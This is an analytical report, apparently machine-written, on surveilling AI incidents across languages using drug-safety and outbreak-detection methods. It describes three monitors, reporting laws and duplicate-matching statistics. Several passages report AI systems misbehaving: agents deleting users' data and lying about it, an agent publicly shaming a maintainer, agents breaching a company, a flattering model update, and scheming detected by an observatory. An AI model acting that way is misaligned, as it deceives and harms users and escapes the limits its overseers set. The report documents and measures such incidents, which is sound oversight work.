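# Multilingual AI Incident Surveillance with Methods from Drug Safety and Epidemic Intelligence

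## What it takes to turn reports into a warning

AI incident surveillance means continually gathering and checking reports of harm from AI systems, in order to notice new or growing harms early enough to limit them. The reports come from news articles, social media posts, complaints and official filings in any language. Two older professions do similar work. Specialists in drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, look for harmful effects of medicines already on sale, and specialists in epidemic intelligence look for outbreaks of disease. Both learned long ago that the number of reports doesn't reliably measure how common a harm is, because people report some harms many times and others never.

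### One incident, three reports

In an invented case, a man in Porto asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot how much of his blood thinner to take. It tells him to take double the safe dose. He does, and spends two days in hospital with internal bleeding. A Portuguese newspaper runs the story three days later and names the pharmacy chain. His daughter in Hamburg complains in German on social media, naming the app but not the town. Three weeks later a Belgian regulator publishes a notice in French about the software company behind the chatbot, mentioning one hospital admission abroad.

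A person or program first has to collect all three. The newspaper is easy to collect, but the post arrives only if the operators chose to watch that platform, and the notice arrives late. The time between an incident and its appearance in a database is the reporting delay, and it can be much longer than three weeks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from submitted news reports.

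The next step is to translate the reports into one working language or use a model that reads several. If the daughter's word *Überdosis* is translated as "overdose", a program might take it for drug abuse or a suicide attempt.

Filtering then removes items that do not describe harm from AI, such as product launches and opinion columns. To do this, operators need a definition of an AI incident, and the most widely adopted one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment.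 An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Near misses count as hazards, so the Porto case would have been a hazard if a pharmacist had caught the dose in time. The definition of an incident is broad enough to include psychological harm, deliberate misuse, and harm done while a system is still in development.

Others define an incident differently. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI Incident Database accepts near harms as incidents, while the European Union's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which are mostly grave harms that have already happened. Two databases drawn from the same news can therefore differ in size simply because they define incidents differently.

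The operators must now match duplicates. A report is one article, post, complaint or filing that describes an incident, and a duplicate is a further report, in any language, of an incident already on record. The three Porto reports have no name in common, as one gives the name of the chain, another the app and the third the company. Incidents normally have multiple reports. By Abraham and colleagues' count, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, or more than four reports per incident.

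Composite reports, such as statistics, surveys and trend stories, are a separate problem because each describes many incidents at once. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's news-based incident monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. After removing composites and duplicates from the 77 matches, they were left with three individual cases. For the same question, the AI Incident Database returned only twelve matches, but an automated count estimated that these contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two composite entries.

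The remaining incidents need labels for kind of system, kind of harm, severity and country, and then they are counted. Suppose one incident of wrong dosing advice turns up in a normal month and the operators have set a threshold of three. The Porto case should add one to the count, but if the matching failed, it adds three and crosses the threshold by itself.

An alert is an automated notice that a count or a single report has crossed a set threshold. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed harm and is strong enough to justify checking, but is not yet confirmed. An analyst who opens an alert and finds one patient described three times has no signal, but probably has one if the reports describe three patients and the company updated the chatbot the month before. The World Health Organization's *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022) uses the two terms almost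 in reverse. There, crossing a threshold produces a signal, a verified signal becomes an "event", and only an event that calls for a response becomes an "alert".

Verification means going back to the original source, asking others, or sending someone to look, to weed out hoaxes, false rumours and processing errors. In Porto this would mean phoning the hospital, asking the company for the record of the conversation, and finding out which version of the chatbot gave the answer. After that, somebody has to act. The company might withdraw the feature, or the regulator might warn pharmacies. WHO lists too little capacity to respond among the common failings of early warning systems, and even the best matching software does not add that capacity.

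### Recall, precision and timeliness

Recall, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the share of true items that a method finds. Precision, which they call positive predictive value, is the share of the items it finds that are true.

Suppose 100 real incidents occur in a year. If a strict filter returns 80 items, 60 of them real, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. If a looser filter returns 200 items, 85 of them real, recall rises to 85% and precision falls to 42.5%. Staff find 25 more incidents, but they must read and reject 115 false items instead of 20. Sidhu and colleagues expect sensitivity and the burden of alerts to become harder to balance as AI systems and their monitors multiply.

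Timeliness, or how soon the warning comes, conflicts with both. An operator who waits for the Belgian notice has more information and can match reports more accurately, but the warning comes three weeks later. The monitor described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* processes news events one to four days old, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. In that monitor, the French notice would probably become a second incident.

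A better classifier or an additional source can improve both recall and precision. The trade-off between them applies once the method is fixed and only its strictness can be adjusted.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A person can judge precision by reading what the system returned, but measuring recall requires a list of everything it should have returned, and nobody has that list for AI harms. Partial evidence suggests that automation alone misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

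### How drug safety monitoring works

The modern system dates from thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. It sold in more than 50 countries and harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that 20% of births to women who took the drug involved malformations, compared with about 1.5% normally. Dr. Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany that year. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* treats McBride's letter as the model for later spontaneous reports, which people send in outside any planned study because they suspect a harm.

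Governments then made such reporting systematic. In 1968, according to *WHODrug*, ten countries that already had national systems founded the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring. A doctor, patient or drug company reports a suspected reaction to the national centre, whose staff review the report and send it to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre maintains. More than 160 countries now take part. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase at the end of 2025, and 39.5 million after removing duplicates. Coverage is uneven. Excluding Covid-19 vaccine reports, the Americas supplied 43.7% of reports of known origin and the African region 1.6%.

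Reports alone can't show how risky a drug is, because they don't include the number of people who took it or the reactions that nobody reported. Analysts therefore look for disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. If liver damage appears in 5% of reports on other drugs and 15% of reports on drug X, the ratio is three, and drug X is worth investigating. The drug may still not be the cause. Doctors may give it to people whose livers were already failing, or a television programme may have prompted a wave of reports. For such reasons, Elhawary, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Global Perspective on the Evolution and Future of Pharmacovigilance*, recommend using spontaneous reports only to detect signals and other data to confirm them. They give the example of a VigiBase analysis that linked a common class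 of stomach-acid drugs to sexual dysfunction. The mechanism is plausible, but the link remains a hypothesis until someone tests it in a proper observational study.

### How epidemic intelligence works

Epidemic intelligence is the collection, filtering, checking and assessment of information from all sources to detect health threats early. It has two channels. The routine one is indicator-based surveillance, in which clinics and laboratories report counts of listed diseases using fixed case definitions. These counts are indispensable, but WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014) describes them as often late or incomplete, and confined to a limited number of known risks, so they leave out new diseases.

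Event-based surveillance fills that gap by watching unstructured sources such as news and rumours. The International Health Regulations require states to notify the WHO of events that may become international health emergencies, and Article 9 recognises the use of unofficial sources like these. *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news* repeats an estimate that about 65% of first reports of outbreaks come from informal sources.

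Turning reports into a warning takes a lot of people. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* describes eight trained staff who go through online dashboards, media and embassy letters every day and keep items that meet set criteria, such as an unusual event or a cluster of deaths. They then cross-check each signal against official statements or ask the other country directly, and count it as an event only if it is verified.

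AI incident surveillance so far resembles the event-based channel, with almost nothing in the indicator-based one. Legal duties to report are narrow, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's rules do not require authorities to pool or publish the reports they receive. Self-driving cars in California are the notable exception, since companies testing them must report every collision and the state also records the miles driven.

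### Where AI differs from a drug or a pathogen

A running total of incidents "with ChatGPT" is hard to interpret because the product changes under the same name, whereas a drug's composition stays the same from month to month. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with little notice. Users complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop their medication, and the company reversed the change about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the episode to argue for a public reporting system similar to the American one for vaccines.

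One AI system also has many uses. A drug is approved for a short list of purposes, and its safety record covers people who took it for those purposes. The same chatbot drafts contracts, tutors children and answers questions about blood thinners, so a rise in dosing errors could go unnoticed in a total made up mostly of reports about other uses.

AI incident surveillance also lacks an agreed list of harms. In drug safety, Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 standard terms for adverse events in use across VigiBase and three other large databases, all from a single medical dictionary. The AI Incident Database hosts several competing classifications, and according to Sidhu and colleagues, no one has applied any of them to the whole collection. There is no agreed unit for counting incidents either, so if the Porto chatbot gives the same wrong answer in forty pharmacies, that could count as one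 incident or forty.

Some AI harm is intended, which is rare with medicines. Fraudsters and hackers do not disclose which tools they use, and most of their failed attempts go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams were getting worse relative to exposure, but had to abandon both analyses.

Perhaps the most serious gap is data on exposure, the amount of use during which harm could occur. Drug regulators can turn to prescription and insurance records, but outsiders usually have to guess how much AI systems are used. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which American chatbot users sought help over suicide or self-harm and got a harmful or inadequate answer rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Anyone who saw only those two figures would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.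 But the total number of conversations in which users sought such help rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated risk per conversation fell by nearly half. The calculation applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, and its uncertainty model gave only a 58.6% probability that risk per use was falling as use grew.

The same paper defends the comparison with pathogens, which also spread through populations of unknown size and leave patchy records. The comparison seems right for gathering, matching and verifying reports, but less convincing for counts and thresholds, which depend on stable products, settled categories and some idea of how much the products are used.

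### The evidence and the questions it can answer

No single kind of study tests the whole chain from report to warning, but each of the studies below tests part of it. Several come only from medicine, so how far their results apply to AI incidents depends on the differences described above.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| AI incident monitors in operation | What do existing systems collect, and how do they sort it? |
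| Matching experiments | How often can software recognise two reports of one incident? |
| Language tests | Do methods that work in English find and classify reports equally well in other languages? |
| Comparisons with fuller records | How much harm never reaches the news or a complaint form? |
| Statistical theory | When is a count too high to put down to chance? |
| Tests on known drug harms | Which thresholds would have caught real harms, and at what cost in false alerts? |
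| Field comparisons of outbreak-detection systems | Which systems noticed real outbreaks first, and which did they miss? |
| Case histories | Why did particular warnings come early, late or in error? |
| Expert assessment | How do people get from a signal to a decision, and do they agree? |

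## AI incident monitors in operation

Three public AI incident monitors collect reports in very different ways. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor receives news stories already grouped into clusters. The AI Incident Database depends on people to submit articles and on editors to file them. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a London think tank, searches the social network X for screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. If the three Porto reports were real, the OECD's software might pick up the newspaper article, the database's editors would see only what someone submitted, and the observatory would probably find nothing.

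### The OECD monitor

The OECD gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event", and tags each event with the concepts that appear in it. The OECD takes only the events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition. A story about a pharmacy's "automatic assistant" could lack such a tag and so never reach the OECD's own software.

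That leaves about 1,000 events a day, which language models have sorted in two passes since November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini first reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Screening with the smaller, cheaper model first keeps costs down, but any incident it discards never reaches GPT-4o.

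The same two models then classify each article separately, using its content instead of the event summary, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. An event that GPT-4o labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, the event is excluded. The vote helps protect against a misleading summary, but it works less well for developing stories, because an event with three early articles about a possible danger and one later article confirming an injury is still labelled a hazard.

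Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in the country, the type and severity of harm, and who was affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software picks by the outlets' rankings in their own countries. The summary therefore leaves out any detail that appears only in other articles, such as the name of the company behind a chatbot.

The last step, grouping, depends on the summaries. The software converts each new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten stored summaries with the most similar embeddings. The o3-mini model then judges whether the new event belongs with any of the ten. If not, the event becomes a new incident or hazard. Limiting the search to ten candidates avoids thousands of comparisons by the model, but it also means the model will miss the right match if it is not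 among the ten.

The OECD adds articles to an event within a four-day window, chosen to capture the peak of media coverage. Slower and often better-informed reports, such as a regulator's findings or a newspaper investigation, will probably become separate events. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which can come months or years after the harm, so it will need a way to match them to earlier events that doesn't depend on timing.

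The OECD gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another, without explaining the difference. Around the end of October 2026, it listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards. Thirty a day since November 2024 would have produced nearly 22,000, even without the older entries, so 30 can't be the average number of new entries over those two years. It could be the recent rate or the number before grouping. Setting an alert threshold would require counting the entries by date instead of using either figure.

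The OECD monitor probably still works mainly from English-language news, though the evidence is thin. *Event Registry data*, a note on the method used before November 2024, gives the daily volume as 150,000 English articles. The current description gives the same number without the word "English", so the stream may not have changed. Some recent entries suggest wider coverage, such as an attempted romance scam in Miaoli, Taiwan, and a WhatsApp fraud in Kocaeli, Türkiye. Local stories like these would be expected to appear first in Chinese and Turkish newspapers, but English-language outlets in both places cover them too.

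The older method used a classifier to determine whether a sentence containing two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, described an AI incident involving them. In testing, its precision was 89% and its recall 90%. A companion model that labelled the type of harm did much worse, at 57% on both measures. The classifier's 90% recall is the share of incident sentences it recognised in a prepared test set, and does not account for harms that no article in the stream described. The OECD's description of the present method includes no accuracy figures.

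The OECD also warns that it does not independently verify the articles' claims. In this report's terms, its entries are closer to sorted reports than to signals.

### The AI Incident Database

Human editors at the AI Incident Database make the decisions that the OECD leaves to language models. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work and the difficulties they face. The database is modelled on cybersecurity's shared list of software vulnerabilities, which gives each flaw one number that everybody can cite. Each AI incident likewise gets one number, and the editors attach to it every article or other third-party report that describes it. They have no four-day limit, so if somebody submitted the Belgian notice three weeks after the Portuguese article, an editor who recognised the case could file both under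 one incident.

The editors accept an entry based on an allegation of harm or near harm, without proof. They file a system that might cause harm later as an "issue", which is roughly what the OECD calls a "hazard", and they plan to align the two terms.

Even human editors can't always tell what counts as a single incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use, and the harm had no clear end, since many children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for each family. Disinformation campaigns pose a similar problem. A single fake video sometimes gets enough coverage for its own entry, but journalists often cover many videos in one story about a campaign, and editors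 then have little choice but to record them together.

The database's proposed category for repeated failures is the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already on file. If a chatbot gave the same wrong dose in 40 pharmacies, for example, this could be counted as one incident and 39 variants. Someone would still have to notice that the causes are the same, and Paeth and colleagues point out that reports of self-driving accidents often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another.

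Careful editing also takes time. In 2024, the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from its scheme for classifying harms and 188 from its scheme for technical causes. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, and the following roundup reported 148 from May to July. This increase of more than a third does not necessarily mean that incidents became more frequent, because the roundups count incidents by when an editor created the entry, and some of the events are older. A few more hours of editing, or a cleared backlog, would produce the same increase.

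Until August 2022, every report in the database was in English. McGregor and Varela (2022), in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages. The software tags each report with its original language and machine-translates it into every language that the site displays. At the time, users could read the site in English and Spanish, and French was due within a month.

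The team deliberately kept to two languages rather than 133, because it had collaborators who could correct bad Spanish and did not trust machine translation in the weakest of the other languages. Even between Spanish and English, the results were understandable but "awkward and inconsistent". McGregor and Varela also describe an error caused by a lack of context. A contributor pointed Google's camera translator at a book by South Korea's first minister of culture. The title literally means "that, that", an expression for having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but "that" is also slang for male genitals, and the program produced an obscene translation. They recommend labelling machine translations, linking to the original text, letting readers report errors, testing each pair of languages before release, and recruiting people who can interpret problems that come up.

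The database can hold a report in Albanian, but only if someone finds the article and submits it. The figure of 133 counts the languages the software can accept, so it doesn't show how international the collection is. The 2022 announcement doesn't include the number of non-English reports received. Their current share is unclear, as is the list of languages that users now see. The share should be easy to count, since every report has a language tag and anyone can download the database.

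### The Loss of Control Observatory

The observatory's founders thought that news-based databases were missing a class of events. When a coding assistant deletes files and then lies about it, newspapers seldom report it, but the user may well post a screenshot. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched X for such posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the prototype.

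They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. They also counted behaviour that met only half of that definition, such as openly disobeying an instruction or concealing something. Incidents did not have to cause harm, so an agent that ignores an order to stop can count even if it breaks nothing. Under the OECD's definition, many of these incidents would be hazards or would not count at all.

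The search collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model screened these posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then examined each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
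|---|---|---|
| Posts from the keyword search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after removing duplicates | 698 | 78% |

A score of 3 means that an ordinary error would explain the behaviour as well as scheming would. At 5, the lowest score that counts, a transcript or screenshot clearly shows the behaviour, and scheming or something like it is the more plausible explanation. The evidence may still be partial or the behaviour minor. A score of 7 is for incidents that should worry a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious, strategic and hidden behaviour. The model is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, and normally to give zero when the user deliberately provoked the behaviour.

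No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer maintainer after he rejected it. Another 29 incidents scored 7, 152 scored 6, and the remaining 516, or 74% of the total, scored 5. A threshold one point higher would have reduced the total from 698 to 182, though neither number is the true one. The total depends heavily on how a language model separates a 4 from a 5 and a 5 from a 6.

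Removing the duplicates took three stages. First, software compared the short summaries that the scoring model had written and grouped those with similar wording, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fell within 60 days and their wording was at least slightly similar, leaving 690 groups. The third stage was a check of every group with three or more posts. The paper calls this check manual review, but its list of software names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

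Removing duplicates is clearly useful. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one story, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, and they would otherwise have made up an eighth of the total.

The second stage can also merge separate incidents. If post A matches post B and post B matches post C, the software groups all three, even when A and C have little in common and are more than 60 days apart. In this way it combined six separate cases in which Claude had deleted different users' data. The final review correctly separated them, but it also split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, which looks like a mistake. The paper describes two of the five as later reports of deletions already in the group and one as a roundup of several companies' failures, which leaves two incidents and a composite report. The difference hardly affects a total of 698, but these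 two groups were among the few that anyone checked, and nobody reviewed the pairs.

To test the scoring, the researchers compared nine language models' ratings of 52 posts with those of two human experts. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two experts scored 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' agreed ratings, and was also the most consistent when it rated the same posts again.

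This result does not show that the model judges better than a person. The agreed score was mostly an average of two people's opinions, which cancels out some of each person's quirks and makes it easier to match than one person's score. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they reported its result. They had picked those posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas in the real stream only one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. A model can do well on a balanced sample and still accept many false items when true ones are that rare. The test also did not cover the cheaper screening model, so nobody knows how many real incidents were among the 3.2 million posts it rejected.

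The result that attracted most attention was a 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the observatory's first month to 319 in its last. Over the same period, posts that passed the screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. This comparison addresses the objection that people were just talking more about AI. However, several companies released new coding agents during those months, so some of the rise may reflect more use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that users may have become better at documenting what they see. Without figures for exposure, they can't separate these explanations.

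Later counts make the trend less clear. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the observatory's August update, gives 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, with a running total of 1,664 by 9 August. The near doubling in July was mostly a return to the spring level after a quiet June. June averaged 5.3 incidents a day and July 9.9, compared with 10.0 in the month to 12 March. The 30 days to 7 August set a record of 11.3 a day, but the previous peak, in March, was 10.5.

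All of this comes from one platform, X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that it attracts technology professionals, that employees often can't share what happens at work, and that less technical users may not recognise odd AI behaviour as worth reporting. They don't list language as a bias, although it surely is one. They also don't routinely contact the people who posted, so some fake screenshots may have got through. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients can report their own suspected reactions to medicines. The comparison seems fair, and is a reason to treat the incidents as drug safety specialists treat spontaneous reports, as grounds for further investigation.

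### What companies must report

Legal duties could supply what newspapers and screenshots lack, namely the company's own logs. So far they supply little to any public database.

The EU's AI Act creates two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, to report them to national authorities. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the deadlines as between 2 and 15 days. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act originally set August 2026 for Article 73, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so that date may no longer hold. Mengesha and colleagues noted that neither article requires the authorities to publish the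 reports they receive.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office is to publish an anonymised annual summary, which may help with policy but is far too slow and general for early warning. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Failure First's *Threat Horizon Q2 2026* (2026).

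The thresholds for mandatory reporting are high. After AI agents from OpenAI breached the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's criteria for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses the case to argue for wider reporting duties. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents of this kind only through outside research and voluntary disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and companies that rogue agents had breached. The brief recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, and specifying which data developers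 must keep. It also proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

The US federal government began to act in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had taken actions nobody had asked for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how quickly it moved. The White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies, responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents.

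The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set. This definition is broader than the OECD's definition of an incident because it includes cases that affect nobody outside the company. Like the observatory's scoring, it excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the system into misbehaving. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting both kinds of event to the agencies. Nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the public will see these reports. Hoefer points out that companies might prefer to keep them private because a frank report about what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher.

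None of the main East Asian laws creates a general duty to report AI incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to manage risk by running a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and submitting the results to the science ministry. It does not require them to report each incident. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and on the government's power to investigate. China's national reporting rules of November 2025 apply to cybersecurity incidents, so they would not normally cover a chatbot's wrong medical advice.

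A multilingual monitor can't count on official filings to fill gaps in its coverage. Even where companies must report incidents, the reporting period usually starts when the company discovers the incident, which can take months. The filing then goes to one authority, in that authority's language and under its definition of an incident.

### Three counts of one summer

From May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database added about 1.6 incidents a day. In July, the observatory recorded about 10 a day from X alone, and the OECD's monitor produces between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day. The three count different things, so comparing these rates doesn't show what share of incidents the database finds. The numbers also can't be added together, because one event can appear in all three.

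AI incident monitors can also record one another's reports as incidents. When news outlets covered the observatory's July count of more than 300 events, the OECD's software filed the coverage as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The machine-written justification for classing it as an incident includes "injury to persons via cyberattacks". According to IT之家, however, the observatory had said that most of the recorded events had not caused major harm. The entry adds one to the OECD's total, and anyone who relied on its justification would also record injuries that the observatory's summary gives little reason to assume.

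Because the OECD publishes its procedure, an outsider can see how this happened. The software classifies a news event as a whole, and none of the published steps separates a story about one harm from a story about three hundred. An outsider can also predict from the procedure that late articles will create extra incidents, but can't tell how often either error occurs. The OECD publishes no error rate for its grouping step, the database's editors can't count what nobody submitted, and the observatory relied on spot checks to improve its duplicate removal. Measuring those errors requires a set of reports in which someone has already identified the ones that describe the same incident.

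## Matching experiments on recognising two reports of one incident

Drug safety centres have had sets of known duplicate reports since at least 2003, because their staff sometimes notice that two reports describe the same patient. Researchers who study news have built similar sets of articles. None of the experiments below used AI incident reports, but the software had the same task of deciding whether two texts that differ in some details describe the same event.

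### How the evidence adds up

Probabilistic record matching compares two reports field by field. For each field, such as country or date, the software takes the chance of seeing these two values if both reports describe one incident, and divides it by the chance of seeing them in two unrelated reports. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the field's weight, in bits:

weight = log₂ [P(both values | same incident) ÷ P(both values | unrelated incidents)]

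A weight of one bit doubles the odds that the reports are duplicates, and a negative weight lowers them. The match score is the sum of the weights.

Agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence that two reports describe the same incident than agreement on a common one. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined 905 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and found that 424 (46.9%) were American. If reports never get the country wrong, two reports of one incident both give "USA" with probability 0.469, and two unrelated reports do so with probability 0.469 × 0.469. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.469, or 2.13, so agreement on "USA" gives about 1.1 bits of evidence. Agreement on India, with 2.3% of incidents, gives 5.4 bits, and agreement on a country with 0.5% gives 7.6.

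"Rare" here means rare in the database. A country may have few entries only because nobody submits articles in its language, and the weight should fall once somebody does.

The score also has to be high because almost all pairs of reports are unrelated. The AI Incident Database's 5,300 reports form about 14 million pairs. If each of its 1,200 incidents had the same number of reports, about 9,000 of those pairs would be duplicates, or one in 1,550. At that rate, a pair needs a score of 10.6 bits to have even odds of being a duplicate and 14.9 bits to reach 95% probability. Agreement on the week of the incident, over four years of data, adds about 7.7 bits. Two reports from the 0.5% country that also agree on the week score 15.3, which is above the 95% threshold. Two American reports from the same week score 8.8 and are still more likely to describe separate incidents.

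### The hit-miss model

Software that required an exact match would miss most duplicates. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, had reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sort 2,297 drug reports by hand. The reviewers found 237 sets of duplicates, but the reports matched on all seven fields compared in only 39 sets (16%). The country matched in 97% of sets and the patient's age in 89%, but the coded reactions matched in only 29%.

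The WHO's database, VigiBase, has long used the hit-miss model, which allows for such errors. Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, presents the version he developed with Roland Orre and Andrew Bate. The model treats every field as an imperfect copy of an unobserved true value. The copy is a hit if it is correct, a miss if it is a random value drawn in proportion to how common each value is, and a blank if it is missing. The frequencies of values and blanks come from the whole database, so the model needs known duplicates, of which Norén had just 38 groups, only to estimate how often fields disagree.

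| Field | Match on the most common value | Match on the rarest value | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1.03 (USA) | 18.45 (Iceland) | −3.80 |
| Sex | 0.68 (female) | 1.22 (male) | −3.22 |
| Drug | 4.77 (aspirin) | 21.23 | −2.30 |
| Reaction | 2.77 (rash) | 20.14 | −0.68 |

The penalty for a mismatch depends on how often true duplicates disagree on that field. Two doctors may well describe one reaction in different words, so a mismatch there carries only a small penalty, but they seldom disagree about the patient's sex, so that mismatch carries a larger one. A field left blank in either report scores zero. Two nearly empty reports can therefore be identical and still, correctly, get a low score.

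Numbers and dates need separate treatment because small errors are more likely than large ones. The model gives 3.18 bits to a pair dated 30 December 1999 and 2 January 2000, even though the day, month and year all differ, compared with about 12 bits for an exact match on a full date.

Adding up weights also assumes that the fields are independent, and often they are not. Suppose half of the incidents in the country with 0.5% of all incidents involve a chatbot sold nowhere else. Simple addition gives 7.6 bits for the country and 8.6 for the chatbot, and the total of 16.3 looks conclusive. But once the reports agree on the country, agreement on the chatbot adds only one bit, since half of that country's reports name it anyway. The correct total is 8.6 bits, which is not enough for even odds that the two reports describe the same incident. Norén's model corrects for this among drugs and reactions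 that often occur together, but not between drugs and countries, which later caused problems.

In one of two tests of the model, Norén took the latest report from each of the 38 known groups of duplicates and ranked the other reports in the database against it, including only those that shared at least one drug and at least one broad type of reaction with it. The known duplicate came first in 36 cases, or 94.7%. This was easier than a monitor's task, because each of the 38 reports was certain to have a duplicate.

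The harder test used 1,559 new reports from Norway, whose national centre had confirmed 19 duplicate pairs. The model flagged 17 pairs, including 12 of the 19, for a recall of 63% and a precision of 71%. In the seven pairs it missed, at least one report lacked an age, an outcome and a date.

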